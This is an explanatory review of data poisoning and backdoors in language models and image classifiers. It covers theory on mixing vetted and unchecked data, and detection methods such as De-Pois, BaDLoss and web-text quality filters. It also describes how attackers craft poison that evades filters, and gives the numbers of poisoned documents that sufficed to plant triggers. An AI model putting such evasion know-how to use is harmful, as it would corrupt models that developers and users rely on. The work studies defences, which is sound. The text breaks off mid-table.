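A small regression shows how harmless-looking poison can become effective. Suppose each training example has two features, one for the task (such as continuing a list of numbers) and one for the trigger (the name Michael). The target is 1 if the example shows the behaviour the attacker wants and 0 otherwise.

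| Example | Task feature | Trigger feature | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The model predicts the target by adding a weight for each feature that is present. Ridge regression chooses the weights that minimise

sum of squared errors + λ × (task weight² + trigger weight²)

The penalty λ keeps the weights small, much as fine-tuning tends to keep a model close to its starting point. An ordinary conversation may contain the trigger but does not contain the task, so the trigger weight alone determines how strongly the backdoor acts.

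With poisoned examples only, the two features always occur together, so any two weights that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly. Of these, an even split has the smallest penalty, because 0.5² + 0.5² is less than 1² + 0². With 100 poisoned examples and λ = 10, both weights are about 0.48. Adding clean examples, which have the task feature and a target of 0, shifts weight from the task to the trigger, because the task feature now also appears without the behaviour.

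| Clean examples | Task weight | Trigger weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.476 | 0.476 |
| 100 | 0.076 | 0.840 |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.901 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.908 |

Every row has the same 100 poisoned examples. Their share of the data falls from 100% to about 1%, while the trigger's weight almost doubles.

This is a simplification of Clarke and colleagues' own model, which makes the task feature much larger than the trigger feature. A name is a small part of a prompt, so without clean data the task takes nearly all the credit, and the trigger starts close to zero instead of at 0.48. Their model also allows clean examples to resemble the poisoned ones only partly. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, the trigger produces a fraction L of the full behaviour:

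L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

The resemblance q runs from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task, while a and c express how strongly the penalty limits the task weight and the trigger weight, respectively. The table above uses a = c = 10 and q = 1. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the formula gives about 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 0.76 when 100,000 clean examples are added.

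The formula accounts for several of their findings. If q is 0, clean data has no effect, as with the general instructions. L cannot exceed 1/(1 + c/n_p), however much clean data a developer adds. In the simplified version, this ceiling is 0.91 for 100 poisoned examples, 0.5 for ten and 0.09 for one. A minimum number of poisoned examples is therefore necessary, regardless of the ratio of poisoned to clean data.

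It also suggests how Clarke and colleagues' results fit with those of Souly and colleagues. In the table, going from no clean examples to 1,000 makes a large difference, but going from 1,000 to 10,000 makes almost none. A web corpus already contains vast amounts of text without the trigger, so a pretraining run probably starts in the range where adding clean data doesn't change the backdoor's strength.

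Clarke and colleagues call their model a simplified hypothesis, and it has clear gaps. It does not include batches, so it cannot explain why the backdoor fades when poison is very scarce. It also predicts that poisoned data alone is never enough to create the backdoor, but Gemma-3-4b-it learned to answer Michael in German when trained on 50,000 or more poisoned lists and no clean ones.

A regression with fixed features may even understate the danger. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) compares a linear classifier with a simple model that can learn a new feature from the data. It calculates how strong a trigger must be to reach a given attack success rate when a fraction π of one class is poisoned. For small π, the required strength grows as π^(−1/2) in the linear classifier but only as π^(−1/4) in the other model, because the learned feature becomes a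 detector for the trigger. If a developer adds enough clean data to cut π by a factor of 100, the attacker needs a trigger ten times as strong against the linear classifier but only about three times as strong against the model that learns a feature. Neural networks trained on small images showed the same ordering. The attacker still needs a stronger trigger as clean data is added, so the theory does not fully explain attacks that need only a constant number of poisoned examples. "Strength" also has no exact equivalent for a phrase in a text. Still, the result is a reason to expect dilution to protect modern networks less than it protects linear models.

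### Rules stated as a ratio

Requiring a minimum ratio of clean to poisoned data cannot bound the risk of a backdoor. In Souly and colleagues' largest model, clean tokens outnumbered poisoned ones by about 620,000 to one, and the backdoor still worked. A stricter ratio would not solve the problem, because the number of poisoned documents it allows grows with the corpus. In a corpus of 260 billion tokens, a limit of one poisoned token in a million would allow about 155 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used, which is more than the number that failed to produce a backdoor but fewer than the number that succeeded. In a corpus of 36 trillion tokens, the size reported for Qwen3, the same limit would allow more than 21,000.

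A rule based on the number of poisoned documents is better but still hard to apply, because the number needed varies widely. Making a model switch languages took 50 to 90 poisoned examples in fine-tuning, while making an agent reliably run a stranger's script took well over 2,500 documents. The number also depends on the trigger, the learning rate, the length of the documents and the size of the model. A developer does not know which backdoor an attacker has chosen, so they would have to plan for the easiest one to implant.

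Vetted text reduces the number of poisoned documents only if it replaces unchecked text. Suppose an unchecked set contains 2,500 poisoned documents. Adding nine times as much vetted text cuts the poisoning rate to a tenth but leaves all 2,500 in place. Replacing a random nine tenths of the set with clean vetted text also cuts the rate to a tenth, but leaves only about 250 poisoned documents, which was still enough for the simplest backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. To get down to about 25, the developer would have to replace 99% of the unchecked set, and would then be close to training on vetted data alone.

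## What theory guarantees when a small vetted set joins a large unchecked one

Mixing vetted text into the unchecked set does little against a backdoor. But a developer can instead use vetted data as a reference to decide which of several conflicting accounts in the unchecked set to believe. Theorists have studied this use for about ten years, and in one result eight vetted examples can replace 40,000. The results depend on assumptions about the unchecked data, and web text does not meet most of them.

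### Several answers that fit the data equally well

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) defined the semi-verified model, the setting for most of this work. A learner receives n data points, of which a fraction α are clean, meaning they come from the distribution it wants to learn about. An attacker may choose the rest arbitrarily after seeing the clean ones. The learner cannot tell which points are clean, but it also has k vetted points known to come from that distribution. The aim is to find out how small k can be.

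If α, the fraction of unchecked points that are genuine, is one half or less, those points may not determine a single answer. Suppose a developer wants the average score that real customers gave a restaurant. Half of the scores lie around 3 out of 10 and half around 8, in groups of the same shape. One group is genuine and an attacker planted the other, but there is no way to tell which from the scores. Collecting more scores in the same proportions would not help. If α were a quarter, the attacker could plant three such groups.

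The learner can still narrow the possibilities to a short list of answers, at least one of which is guaranteed to be accurate. This is called list-decodable learning, an idea from earlier work on clustering. For the restaurant, the list would be 3 and 8, and one or two vetted scores would probably be enough to choose between them.

About log m vetted points are enough to pick the right candidate from a list of m. After k vetted points, the chance that a particular wrong candidate fits them better than the right one is roughly e^(−ck), where c is a constant. The chance that any wrong candidate does so is at most m × e^(−ck), which becomes small once k is somewhat larger than (log m)/c. Squaring the number of candidates therefore only doubles the vetted points required.

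The argument also works in reverse. If k vetted points are enough to solve a problem, a learner with no vetted points can draw k unchecked ones at random and treat them as vetted. All k will be genuine with probability α^k, so repeating this about (1/α)^k times gives a list of answers that probably includes a good one. With α = 0.1 and k = 3, the list has about 1,000 answers. So if every adequate list must be long, a few vetted points cannot be enough.

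Charikar and colleagues point out that unchecked data cannot reduce the need for vetted data unless the learner assumes something about it. They assume that a substantial fraction is genuine, but for some problems even that does not help. *Distribution Testing in the Presence of Arbitrarily Dominant Noise with Verification Queries* (Black and Ye, 2025) gives an example about the bias of a coin, which also applies to film reviews. Suppose that half of a film's reviews are genuine, and that 55% of the genuine reviews and 45% of the planted ones are favourable. Half of all the reviews are then favourable, just as they would be if both groups were evenly divided, so a developer could read millions of unchecked reviews without learning what real viewers thought. Estimating the favourable share of genuine reviews to within 5 percentage points would take about 1/0.05² = 400 vetted reviews, ignoring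 constant factors. The developer would need just as many without any unchecked reviews.

### Estimating an average

Unchecked data is more useful when each data point has many dimensions, meaning it consists of many numbers. Charikar and colleagues explain that this is because an attacker's planted points can move the answer only slightly if they resemble the genuine ones, and if they differ a lot, they form a separate group that the learner can identify.

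Their basic result concerns the mean of the genuine points. It assumes that these points come independently from one distribution, with a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction. The learner can then produce a list of about 1/α candidate means, one of which lies within a distance of roughly

σ/√α

of the true mean, ignoring a logarithmic factor. If α is at least 0.51, a single candidate is enough.

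The argument behind this formula uses stable groups of points. A group is stable if it makes up at least a fraction α of the data and its average hardly changes when most of its members are removed. The genuine points form such a group. Their standard deviation is at most σ, so the average of any fraction β of them lies within σ/√β of their overall average. The learner collects stable groups that overlap very little until it can find no more. Only about 2/α such groups fit into the dataset. The genuine group must overlap substantially with one of them, since otherwise the learner could have added it. The average of the overlap is close to the averages of both groups, so the two groups have similar averages. The overlap may contain as little as a fraction α/2 of the genuine points, which gives the σ/√α in the formula.

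Searching through all possible groups would take far too long, so the practical algorithm gives every data point its own estimate of the answer, with a penalty that keeps the estimates close together. Points that pull the estimates apart too strongly must be outliers, and the algorithm reduces their weight until it ignores them.

The guarantee is more useful in higher dimensions. With α = 0.01, the error is about 10σ. In one dimension, a guarantee with an error that large is useless, because a single vetted point would usually be within 2σ of the mean. In 10,000 dimensions, a typical genuine point can be 100σ from the mean, so an error of 10σ is a big improvement. Collecting more unchecked data does not reduce this error if α stays the same.

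Charikar and colleagues extend the result from means to any model with a convex loss. With a convex loss, training cannot get stuck at a minimum that is not the lowest. Their bound on the extra loss is again proportional to 1/√α. For a linear classifier, which is a little closer to a language model than a mean is, they call the bound "essentially vacuous". It allows an extra loss of about 1/√α, which is never less than 1, while a classifier that gives both labels a 50% chance on every example has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69.

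### Crowdsourced answers

The clean fraction can be much smaller if each source answers several questions. Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, consider n statements that are each true or false. Every reviewer judges a random selection of r statements. A fraction α of the reviewers are reliable and get each answer wrong with probability p, and the others may answer however an attacker likes. The learner also knows the true values of a few randomly chosen statements. It can recover nearly all of the others if

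α > 1 / (2 − 2p)^r

If each reviewer judges ten statements and reliable reviewers make no mistakes, the threshold for the share of reliable reviewers is 1/1,024, so more than 99.9% of reviewers can be malicious. If reliable reviewers are wrong 10% of the time, the threshold rises to about 1/357.

Any r statements have 2^r possible combinations of true and false. When α is above the threshold, the reliable reviewers alone make the correct combination appear in more than 1/2^r of the reviews of those statements. At least one other combination must then appear in less than 1/2^r of them, so the learner can rule it out. Repeating this for every set of r statements leaves only a limited number of substantially different answers to the whole problem, and the learner uses the vetted statements to identify the right one. In the simplest case, the statements in each pair must be either both true or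 both false, so all n statements have the same value, and one vetted statement determines it.

At the threshold itself, the malicious reviewers can make all 2^r combinations equally common, and the unchecked reviews then contain no information.

The number of vetted statements needed does not depend on n, but it may still be large. With ten statements per reviewer (r = 10), an error rate of 5% and a 5% chance of failure, one version of the result needs about 660 vetted statements, ignoring constant factors, but it seems to require a very slow algorithm. The fast algorithm needs more than 60 million vetted statements. The theorem also requires about n^r reviewers, which is 10^30 for 1,000 statements and r = 10. With r = 2, a million reviewers would be enough, but the threshold for α would be 1/4.

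The learner may also get a small share of the statements wrong, and Meister and Valiant show that this is sometimes unavoidable. If only a few of the n statements are false, a small random vetted set will probably contain none of them. The theorem therefore gives a developer little assurance that the learner will judge one particular claim correctly, such as the claim that lettuce cures cancer.

### Eight vetted points instead of 40,000

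An error of several standard deviations is too large for many purposes. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (Chen, Compton and colleagues, 2025) shows that the learner can reach any chosen error ε by making a longer list. The paper assumes that the genuine points follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) in d dimensions. The learner does not know the mean, but knows that the dimensions are uncorrelated and that each has a standard deviation of exactly 1.

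The list has at most L candidates, where, up to constant factors,

log L ≈ log²(1/α) / ε²

vetted points needed ≈ log L / ε²

unchecked points needed ≈ d^(log L) + e^L

Chen and colleagues also prove that the formula for log L cannot be improved by more than a constant factor.

The number of vetted points does not depend on d because the learner uses them only to compare candidates two at a time. For each pair, it draws a line through the two candidates and projects the vetted points onto it. The candidate closer to the average of the projected points wins, so each comparison uses only one dimension, whatever d is. The learner then chooses any candidate that beats every other candidate not very close to it.

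Without unchecked data, the learner would have to average the vetted points. The average of k points has a squared error of 1/k in each dimension and d/k over all d dimensions, so reaching an error of ε takes d/ε² points. The table compares the two methods for 10,000 dimensions and α = 0.5, with all constants set to 1.

| Target error ε | Vetted points, used alone | Vetted points, with unchecked data | Unchecked points needed |
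|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40,000 | 8 | About 50 million |
| 0.1 | 1,000,000 | 4,800 | A number with more than 10^20 digits |

With a target error of 0.5, the unchecked data reduces the number of vetted points the algorithm needs by a factor of 5,000, even though half of the unchecked data may be poisoned. With a target of 0.1, the algorithm still needs far fewer vetted points, but it requires more unchecked points than anyone could collect.

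The first row also depends heavily on the constants, which Chen and colleagues do not calculate. If the constant in the formula for log L were 2, the vetted points needed would rise only from 8 to 15, but the unchecked points needed would rise from 50 million to about 2 × 10^20. The saving also disappears when there are few dimensions. In one dimension, four vetted points alone would be enough for an error of 0.5.

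The assumption that the learner knows the spread of the genuine data is also essential. Charikar and colleagues prove that if the learner knows only an upper limit on the spread, the number of vetted points must grow with the number of dimensions. The genuine points might be slightly less spread out along one direction, with their mean shifted in that direction. An attacker can then add points that make the whole dataset perfectly symmetrical, which hides the direction of the shift. The number of possible directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and only the vetted points can be used to identify the right one.

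For 10,000 dimensions, α = 0.5 and a standard deviation of at most 1, the formula implies that no method can reliably get the error below about 0.13 with fewer than 9,998 vetted points, however much unchecked data it uses. Reaching that error with vetted points alone would take about 560,000 of them, so adding unchecked data could still greatly reduce the number needed. However, the vetted set must grow as the number of dimensions increases.

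### Choosing which documents to check

In the semi-verified model, the vetted points are a random sample. Black and Ye ask whether a learner would need less vetting if it first examined the unchecked data and then chose which points to have vetted.

For some problems, choosing which records to check greatly reduces the number of checks needed. Suppose a shop sells a million products, half of its recorded purchases are fake, and it wants to know whether the genuine purchases are spread evenly across the products. It needs to detect a deviation from evenness of 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a random vetted sample, it would need about 100,000 vetted purchases, and unchecked records would not reduce this number. If the shop can choose which purchases to check, one of Black and Ye's methods needs about 40,000 checks and roughly a million records. A second method needs only about 200 checks,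 but 200 million records. These figures ignore constant and logarithmic factors.

In the first method, the learner looks for pairs of purchases of the same product and checks a random selection of them. An uneven distribution produces more of these pairs. Checking unmatched purchases would waste effort because they are much less informative. Versions of both methods work even if an attacker chooses the fake records after seeing the genuine ones.

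For other problems, choosing which examples to vet does not help. In the film review example, nothing in the unchecked reviews indicates which ones are worth checking. Black and Ye leave open whether choosing would help with more general learning tasks, so the result does not show that a developer could vet less text for a language model. It does suggest that random sampling may waste reviewers' time.

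### Sources with different amounts of poison

A real corpus is rarely divided into one perfectly clean part and one very dirty part. Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, give each data point its own known probability of being corrupted. They ask how best to estimate a mean when all the genuine points lie within a distance R of some centre. The smallest squared error that any method can guarantee is, up to a constant factor, R² times the minimum over t of

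1/N(t) + t²

where N(t) is the number of points whose probability of corruption is at most t. The first term is the random error from having a limited number of points, and the second is the damage from corruption. The learner can achieve this error by choosing the best t, discarding every point above it and averaging the rest.

For example, a developer might have 10,000 vetted points, a million points with a 0.1% chance of corruption and 100 million with a 10% chance. The vetted points alone give 1/10,000 = 0.0001. Adding the second group reduces this to about 0.000002. Adding the third group raises it to about 0.01, a hundred times worse than using only the vetted points. The developer should therefore use the first two groups and discard the third.

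Adding a very large unchecked set to a vetted set of N points helps only if the unchecked set's corruption rate is below about 1/√N. This threshold is 1% for 10,000 vetted points and 0.1% for a million, so a developer with more vetted data should be stricter about what to add to it. Even so, adding web text would help in most cases under this rule. In Souly and colleagues' largest model, poison made up 0.00016% of the tokens. At that rate, unchecked data would improve an average unless the developer already had about 400 billion vetted points. The same amount of poison planted a backdoor, which a bound on average error does not rule out.

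The rule also fails for some high-dimensional data. Chaudhuri and colleagues' upper and lower bounds for Gaussian data differ by a factor of √d, and they note that their upper bound is too pessimistic in the semi-verified case. Discarding every source with a 50% corruption rate would lose the savings Chen and colleagues achieved.

A developer would also need rough estimates of the corruption rates, which are hard to make for a website that nobody has examined. In the model, each point is corrupted independently at random, but a real attacker would choose the pages that are easiest or most useful to poison.

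### Honest pages that are not representative

For web text, α is the share of documents that come from the distribution the developer wants, which is not simply one minus the poisoning rate. If a developer wants a model to give sound medical advice, then advertisements, outdated pages and sincere mistakes all reduce α, even though no attacker planted them. The theorems also assume that the genuine points are independent samples from that distribution. The honest part of the web violates this assumption, because people write more about some subjects than others and copy from one another.

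Adding data can do harm even when the data contains no errors. In *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions*, Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty (2026) study binary classification where an adversary looks at n clean examples and adds more, all with correct labels. These additions invalidate the guarantees of every learning method previously known to be optimal for this task.

One of these methods, the one-inclusion graph algorithm, can have an error rate of 25% on a very simple problem, however large n is. Methods that train several classifiers and take a vote are affected less. A few added examples are enough to raise their guaranteed error from about D/n to about D log(n/D)/n, where D measures the complexity of the rules the learner considers. For D = 10 and n = 10,000, with constants set to 1, it rises from 0.1% to 0.7%.

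A learner that picks any rule that fits all the data keeps its original guarantee of D log(n/D)/n however many examples the adversary adds. Every label is correct, so the adversary cannot make the true rule look wrong. Larsen and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why minimizing loss, which is also how developers train language models, works so well in practice. But their theorem requires D to be small compared with n and assumes that one of the available rules fits every example. Neither condition is likely to hold for a large language model trained on web text.

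### Neural networks

The general theorem of Charikar and colleagues assumes a convex loss, so it does not apply to neural networks, whose loss is not convex. Their algorithm would also be impractical for a large language model because it keeps a separate set of parameters for every data point. For a billion documents and a model with 7 billion parameters, that would be 7 × 10^18 numbers.

A developer might instead apply the theorem on means to each step of training. At each step, the training program calculates a gradient for every example, which is the direction in which that example would move the parameters, and averages the gradients. An attacker who plants documents tries to distort this average. But the theorem requires at least d/α data points, where d is now the number of parameters, so for the same model each step would need at least 7 billion documents. Even with that many documents,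 errors from each step could add up over training, and the theorem does not limit their total.

Every vetted point must also be genuine. If a learner compares candidates using the average of eight vetted points, one extreme poisoned point can reverse the result. A small random sample will probably be clean, but a sample collected on a subject that an attacker has targeted may not be.

### A minority overall, a majority on one topic

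Poison is normally such a small part of a web corpus that the problem of several equally plausible answers seems not to arise. An attacker can create it by choosing a rare topic. Suppose that a corpus of a billion pages contains 40 honest pages about an uncommon drug, and an attacker plants 250 more. The poisoning rate for the corpus is 0.000025%. On the subject of the drug, however, the clean fraction is

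α = 40 / (40 + 250) ≈ 0.14

The attacker could use all 250 pages to support one false claim, giving it six times as many pages as the truth, or split them among six false claims, each with at least as many pages as the truth. In either case, counting pages would not identify the truth.

If the honest pages agree with one another, a few vetted pages about the drug would be enough to choose among these seven accounts, since log 7 is about 2. However, with only 40 honest pages about the drug per billion, a random vetted set would need about 50 million pages to include two of them on average. A developer who knew that the drug was a target could find two reliable pages in minutes, but developers don't know which topics attackers will target, and there are a great many rare topics.

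The corpus is too small for the more precise theorems to help. The basic result on means requires at least as many genuine points as dimensions, so 40 honest pages would support at most 40 dimensions, far fewer than a useful description of a page's content is likely to need. With α = 0.14 and ε = 0.5, Chen and colleagues' formulas require about 63 vetted pages, more than the number of honest pages in the corpus. They also require a number of unchecked pages that is nearly three million digits long, while the corpus has only 290 pages.

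A backdoor trigger is the extreme case of a rare topic. If no honest page contains the attacker's phrase, the clean fraction of pages with that phrase is zero, and vetted pages cannot show which response to it is right.

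## Using vetted data to find poison in the rest

A vetted set that never mentions the attacker's phrase cannot show how a model should respond to it, but a developer might still be able to use the set to detect that pages containing the phrase are unusual. If poisoned documents differ measurably from vetted ones, the developer can search the unchecked set for those differences and discard the documents that have them before training. Researchers have tried measuring how a document changes a model's results on the vetted set, how well the document fits a model of vetted data, and how quickly a model learns it.

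### Results on the vetted set

The simplest test is to train one model with a batch of unchecked documents and another without it, then compare their results on the vetted set. If the batch makes the results worse, the developer rejects it. This suits attacks that aim to damage a model in general, because the test measures that kind of damage. However, it takes a lot of compute, because every batch needs its own training run. The batches also have to be large, since a single document in a corpus of a billion changes the results too little to notice, and rejecting a batch discards all the good documents in it.

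The test is also a poor way to find backdoors, which are designed not to change results on ordinary inputs. Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with and without a planted patch. The classifier trained on clean data was right on 93.35% of ordinary test pictures. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the patch worked 99.81% of the time, but accuracy on ordinary pictures rose slightly to 94.08%, so a developer who rejected only batches that lowered accuracy would have kept the poisoned data.

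### A model of normal data

Another approach is to train a model on the vetted set to recognise normal data, then discard whatever it scores as abnormal. *De-Pois* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) does this in three steps, without needing knowledge of the attack.

1. Enlarge the vetted set. One neural network, the generator, invents examples while another, the discriminator, tries to tell them from vetted ones, and each improves by competing with the other. A third network checks that the invented examples fit their labels. This continues until the vetted and invented examples together are about as numerous as the original training set.
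2. Train a second generator and discriminator on the enlarged set and keep the discriminator. It now gives high scores to examples that resemble clean data.
3. Score every unchecked example and reject those that score too low. The cut-off is 1.96 standard deviations below the average score of the enlarged set. For CIFAR-10 the average was −0.573 and the standard deviation 0.211, so the cut-off was −0.986.

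The table gives the percentage of examples that De-Pois classified correctly as clean or poisoned, for vetted sets of different sizes. There was one poisoned example for every five clean ones.

| Attack | Vetted share 5% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtly altered photographs with correct labels | 75.6 | 86.9 | 92.7 |
| Poison made by a generator network | 75.6 | 78.3 | 82.8 |
| Wrong labels on simple two-dimensional data | 88.9 | 92.9 | 93.1 |
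| False house prices | 83.2 | 83.8 | 84.0 |

Chen and colleagues then reduced the vetted share further for three of these attacks, leaving out the generator network. They report that performance fell from about 90% to 70% on average as the share went from 5% to 0.5%, although their table shows an average accuracy closer to 83% at the 5% share. A 0.5% share is 250 pictures in CIFAR-10's training set but only about three points in the two-dimensional training data. The decline may therefore reflect the number of vetted examples more than their share, and it does not show that a web corpus would need 5% vetted text.

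When the vetted set itself contained poison, performance fell by 10% on average. It then changed little as the poison increased, but dropped quickly once more than a fifth of the vetted set was poisoned. This method tolerated far more poison than the detector that Zeng and colleagues broke with one poisoned image in a hundred, so how clean a vetted set must be depends heavily on the method.

Detection also depends on how well the vetted set covers the full dataset. De-Pois became less accurate when the vetted set included only some of the ten classes, because its generator cannot produce convincing examples of a class missing from that set. In web text, the equivalent would be a missing language or subject.

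### Loss curves

A model's loss on a training example usually falls during training, and the way it falls may reveal whether the example is poisoned. Some earlier defences assumed that models learn backdoors unusually fast, and others assumed unusually slowly. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2024) found both patterns, depending on the attack, so its method, BaDLoss, looks for both.

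The developer mixes 250 clean examples into the training data, trains for 30 passes and records the loss on every example after each pass. An example's suspicion score is the average distance between its loss curve and the 50 most similar clean curves. Suppose that a clean example has losses of 2.3, 1.1 and 0.4 over three passes. An example with losses of 2.3, 0.2 and 0.0 is at a distance of

√(0² + 0.9² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.98

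from it, and one that the model learns slowly, with losses of 2.3, 2.2 and 1.9, is at a distance of about 1.9. The developer discards the 40% of examples with the highest scores and trains a new model on the rest.

Alex and colleagues wanted a method that handles several attacks at once, because different people can poison the same web data. They planted seven backdoors together in CIFAR-10 and six in a set of traffic sign images. Their method, BaDLoss, reduced the average attack success rate to 7.98% on CIFAR-10 and 10.29% on the traffic signs. With the other defences they tested, the rate averaged 64.48% and 84.28%.

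BaDLoss had mixed results against only one backdoor at a time. On CIFAR-10 it cut the attacks' average success rate from 79% to 4%, but accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 92% to 85%. On the traffic signs it left the success rate at 33%, while an older defence that looks for a small trigger in the finished model reduced it to 10%.

The vetted set has only 250 clean examples, which a developer could easily collect. The bigger problem is how much clean data the method discards. Poison made up about 8% of the CIFAR-10 data and 10% of the traffic signs, so even if BaDLoss found all of it, discarding 40% of the training data also removed at least a third of the clean examples. Alex and colleagues warn that these are more likely to come from minority classes, whose loss curves are less stable because the model trains on few similar examples. They also warn that an attacker who knows the method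 could design poison whose loss curve looks clean.

The method may not carry over to pretraining. Alex and colleagues cite work showing that the loss curves of clean and poisoned images become much more alike in contrastive learning, which trains without labels. Language models also pretrain without labels, though in a different way. Pretraining also often uses most documents only once or a few times, so a developer would have to train a separate, smaller model to get the curves.

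### Filters for web text

Developers already compare web pages with a reference set when they filter for quality. A typical quality classifier scores each page by its resemblance to text that somebody considers good. This resembles De-Pois, but the classifier detects signs of good writing, which an attacker's text may also have. In tests by Graf and colleagues, nearly half of the pages with planted comments that reached the quality filter passed it.

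In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested filters on material from real campaigns. In August 2026 they collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain, a service that feeds faulty text and code to crawlers. Three reviewers read a sample of 322 and found false facts, broken logic or misused programming functions in 68% of them. The researchers then ran the code through the filters used to prepare the training data for StarCoder2, a family of open language models for code. The filters passed 93.6% of it, compared with 95.0% of unfiltered files from GitHub.

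Another test used the output of a crawler tarpit, a program that traps crawlers in an endless maze of meaningless pages. The filters kept 16.4% of it. After a small change in punctuation they kept 91.9%, though the text made no more sense than before. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such filters judge a document by its format and do not check whether its content is correct.

A language model could check the content instead, but the six that Zhang and colleagues tried were unreliable. The models' agreement with the reviewers' verdicts on the Poison Fountain sample ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The reviewers' agreement with one another was 0.92.

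Little of this material seems to have reached training data so far. Zhang and colleagues found 14 Poison Fountain documents and 495 pages from a tarpit called Nepenthes in Common Crawl's releases from January to June 2026. One Nepenthes page, captured in early 2025, had entered the FineWeb corpus. The researchers could check only addresses that Reddit users had disclosed, so the true numbers are probably higher.

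Anomaly detectors have also struggled to find poison in fluent text. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests three of them on poisoned pairs of instructions and responses, running each on the instructions alone, the responses alone and the two together. In most of these nine combinations, the detector found no poison, because the poisoned pairs read like ordinary examples on the same subject.

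A more sensitive detector tends to reject more honest data. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for captioned images that combines six signs of poison. In its tests on datasets with no poison, the filter still removed some examples, even when several signs had to agree. Forethought's research note *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (January 2026) leaves open whether data filtering can be cheap and reliable without more false positives. The note is mainly about insiders and hackers, who could insert more poison than a stranger on the web.

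Computing power is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Reading a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per model parameter, and training on it takes six. For the 500-billion-parameter model and 11 trillion tokens mentioned earlier, scoring the whole corpus once with a one-billion-parameter detector would take less than a thousandth of the computation needed for training. Training the detector for 30 passes over the corpus to record loss curves would add about 6%.

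False positives are a more serious problem because poison is rare. If the scores of clean examples follow a bell curve, the De-Pois cut-off rejects about 2.5% of those examples. In a corpus of a billion documents with 250 poisoned ones, it would reject 25 million clean documents, or at least 100,000 for every poisoned one it catches. No team could read them all to find the poison. Developers already discard most of what they crawl, so discarding the rejected documents unread might be acceptable, provided they are not concentrated in a few languages or subjects.

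Missed poison matters more for some bounds than for others. A detector that catches 90% of 250 poisoned documents leaves 25, fewer than the 100 that failed to create a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. If the attacker plants 2,500, the same detector leaves 250, which was enough to create one in those experiments. But a tenfold reduction in poison helps limit average loss however much poison there was to begin with.

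### Attackers who know the filter

These calculations assume that the detection rate stays the same when attackers respond to the detector. The clearest evidence that it might change comes from simple classifiers, for which researchers can calculate nearly the worst possible attack.

Steinhardt and colleagues studied two filters for data with two classes. The sphere filter finds the centre of each class and removes examples too far from their own centre. The slab filter measures that distance only along the line through the two centres, to ignore features that do not help separate the classes. The two filters can work together.

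The researchers distinguished between fixed filters, which the poison cannot affect, and data-dependent filters, which estimate the centres from the contaminated data. In practice, a developer can approximate a fixed filter by estimating the centres from vetted examples alone.

On images, none of the attacks tested against the filter with true centres raised the error above 4%, even with 30% poison. When the centres were estimated from contaminated data, an attack raised the error on handwritten digits to 40%. It put almost all the poison in one place, which pulled the estimated centre towards it and rotated the slab until the poison fell inside. With up to 5% poison, the data-dependent filter still had a useful guarantee.

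On text, 3% poison nearly doubled the error on the IMDB film reviews even when the filter used the true centres. Each digit consists of 784 numbers, but the reviews contain 89,527 different words, most of which have little to do with whether the reviewer liked the film. The two centres are close together and the filter has to allow a lot of variation around them, which leaves room for harmful examples. Documents for a language model vary even more, so this result is discouraging for text filters based on a vetted set.

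Koh and colleagues extended the attacks to five kinds of filter, which removed examples that were far from their class centre, far along the line between centres, far from their nearest neighbours, badly predicted by a trained model, or outside the main patterns of variation in the data. All the existing attacks they tried failed against these filters, but their own attacks, designed to evade the filters, got through and caused the large increases in error described earlier.

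Poisoned examples that were grouped together got past the filters that are sensitive to a few points. Other filters are less sensitive, so Koh and colleagues treated the filter's rules as constraints and searched for the most harmful examples that satisfied them. To make this search practical, they first chose a bad model that fitted the training data well, then looked for poison that would lead the learner to it. The final model predicts this poison easily, so a developer cannot remove it by discarding examples with high loss.

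All five filters learned what was normal from the contaminated data. A vetted set would have prevented part of this problem, because poisoned examples cannot make one another look normal if the filter measures distance only to vetted examples. But an attacker who knows the filter's rules can still search for harmful examples that pass the filter, as the film review result with the true centres shows.

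Koh and colleagues gave the attacker generous advantages, including knowledge of the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. A stranger posting on the web would know much less. Forethought suggests companies could restrict information about their filters if attackers learn to evade them. This might help, but Steinhardt and colleagues note that security researchers widely consider relying on secrecy poor practice, because a determined attacker can often work out how a system operates.

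### Backdoor or rare feature

Detection has a deeper problem that would remain even if the attacker knew nothing about the filter. Khaddaj and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that a backdoor trigger is just another feature of the data. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. The trained classifier then tended to label pictures of other things as cats when they added a hat. The altered training pictures all still showed cats, and cats in hats could easily occur in an unpoisoned dataset.

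Some features in honest data work the same way as planted triggers. In the unaltered ImageNet, adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a classifier label the whole picture "tennis ball". In CIFAR-10, antlers make a classifier more likely to answer "deer". A method that flags every such feature would flag ordinary tennis balls, but one that accepts them might accept the hats too.

A defence therefore has to assume something about the attack or about the data. Khaddaj and colleagues identify four common assumptions, each with a way to violate it:

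| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Poisoned examples form a separate group inside the network | An attacker designs poison that blends in |
| The trigger is small or has a particular shape | The trigger is an ordinary object, such as a hat |
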